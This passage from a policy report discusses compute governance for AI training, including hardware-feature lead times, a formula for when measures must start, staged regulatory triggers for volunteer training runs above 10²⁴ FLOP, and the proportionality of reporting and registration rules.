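Governments can change some rules in months, but putting new features into most of the world's chips takes years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates compute reporting and the use of cloud billing records as deployable now, and customer checks as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no basic research. It cites an estimate that chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of them into use. If work began in January 2027, such chips would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

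Getting the technology ready accounts for only part of the delay. A January 2021 executive order called for US cloud providers to run checks on their customers, but those checks are still not in force.

Older chips would remain useful for years after that. Orion-100B ran on A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, at about $1.25 per chip-hour. Rahman finds that the 80-gigabyte A100 is often the best choice for an evader too, because it is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed.

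A measure with a lead time of L years has to begin while the largest run is still well below the limit it is meant to protect:

$$C_{\text{start}} = \frac{C_{\text{limit}}}{g^{L}}$$

For a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and fivefold growth, this gives the following starting points.

| Measure | Assumed lead time | Start when the largest run reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting definitions | 3 months | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
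| Data sharing between cloud providers | 1 year | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Complete register of small clusters | 2 years | 4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Chips that count their own operations | 5.5 years or more | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP or less |

Covenant-72B has already passed the last two. At 20-fold growth, the starting point for data sharing would be 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the current record. Unless growth slows sharply, chip features can no longer arrive in time for the first volunteer run above 10²⁵ FLOP, but they could still matter for later runs and for international agreements.

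*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives another reason to start early. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips, so a few governments could impose a common standard. If production spreads to more countries before the features are ready, that may no longer be possible.

Governments could spend years preparing for a threat that never comes. They can limit that risk by developing a measure without requiring anyone to use it. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the reference servers for location checks by signal delay would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Research and prototypes burden almost nobody, and a government can stop funding them. Features built into chips are harder to withdraw, so lawmakers should decide in advance what would justify switching them on.

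### Conditions for tightening and relaxing the rules

The evidence supports a staged response, in which each step has a public trigger. The stages below are one possible version.

| Condition | Response | Who bears the burden | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer runs stay below 10²⁴ FLOP (the position now) | Clear counting rules, legal protection for cloud providers that report suspicions, research on attestation | A few dozen companies, taxpayers | Easy |
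| A network announces a run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance notice, a legal representative, tests before release, data sharing on very large cloud jobs | Network coordinators, large cloud customers | Fairly easy, if agencies delete the records |
| Tests find a dangerous ability that other open models lack | Licenses for large coordinators, power to pause a run | Network coordinators and their contributors | Fairly easy for the rules, impossible for published parameters |
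| Strong evidence of hidden runs, or a ban on large runs | Chip registry with location checks, surprise inspections, registration of small clusters | Chip owners, including universities and hospitals | Difficult |

A trigger at 10²⁴ FLOP would give regulators about 17 months before volunteers reached 10²⁵ if training compute grew fivefold a year, but only nine months if it grew 20-fold. Nine months may be too short to set up data sharing, so legislators should grant the necessary powers beforehand. Regulators should also act when a network announces a training run rather than when it finishes the model, because training can be quick. Pluralis-8B took 40 days to train, less than half the 90 days that cloud operators got to comply with the November export rule.

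Regulators should watch the kinds of hardware and contributors used in training, as well as the amount of compute. Macrocosmos plans to move in steps from uniform rented chips to mixed hardware, then to machines that can drop out at short notice, untrusted contributors and finally consumer devices. Each step would enlarge the pool of available chips, and admitting untrusted contributors would also weaken the company's control over who takes part. Pluralis-8B shows that consumer cards can be used to train a small model. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on such cards would be much stronger evidence that Epoch AI's higher ceilings are achievable. Regulators could follow these developments through public announcements, without monitoring anyone's network traffic.

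Other signs would justify relaxing the rules. The advance-notice rule could lapse if no volunteer run had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2028, which would mean growth had been less than half the rate in the table's slowest row. It could also lapse if companies were openly publishing models with the same abilities, since restricting volunteers would then prevent little harm. An expiry date would make lawmakers review the evidence instead of leaving an unnecessary rule in place.

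Requiring advance notice of training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more easily passes a proportionality test. It would give regulators time to examine a model before release, and no volunteer run with a known compute total has reached that threshold. Data sharing between providers is harder to justify on the evidence from volunteers alone because it reveals information about many lawful customers' business, though limiting it to very large jobs would help. Registering every cluster above 16 H100s would fail the test today. It would burden medical and university projects to enforce a ban that no country has adopted, and governments could keep using the lists of chip owners after the original reason for collecting them had gone.

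Public triggers of this kind work for volunteers, but not for developers who hide their runs. The best guide to when to act against those developers is how much they would gain by hiding. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is tiny compared with the cost of hiding a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer has almost no financial reason to evade that law. A ban on large training runs would create a much stronger motive, so any government that adopts one should have its chip registry and inspectors ready on the day the ban takes effect.
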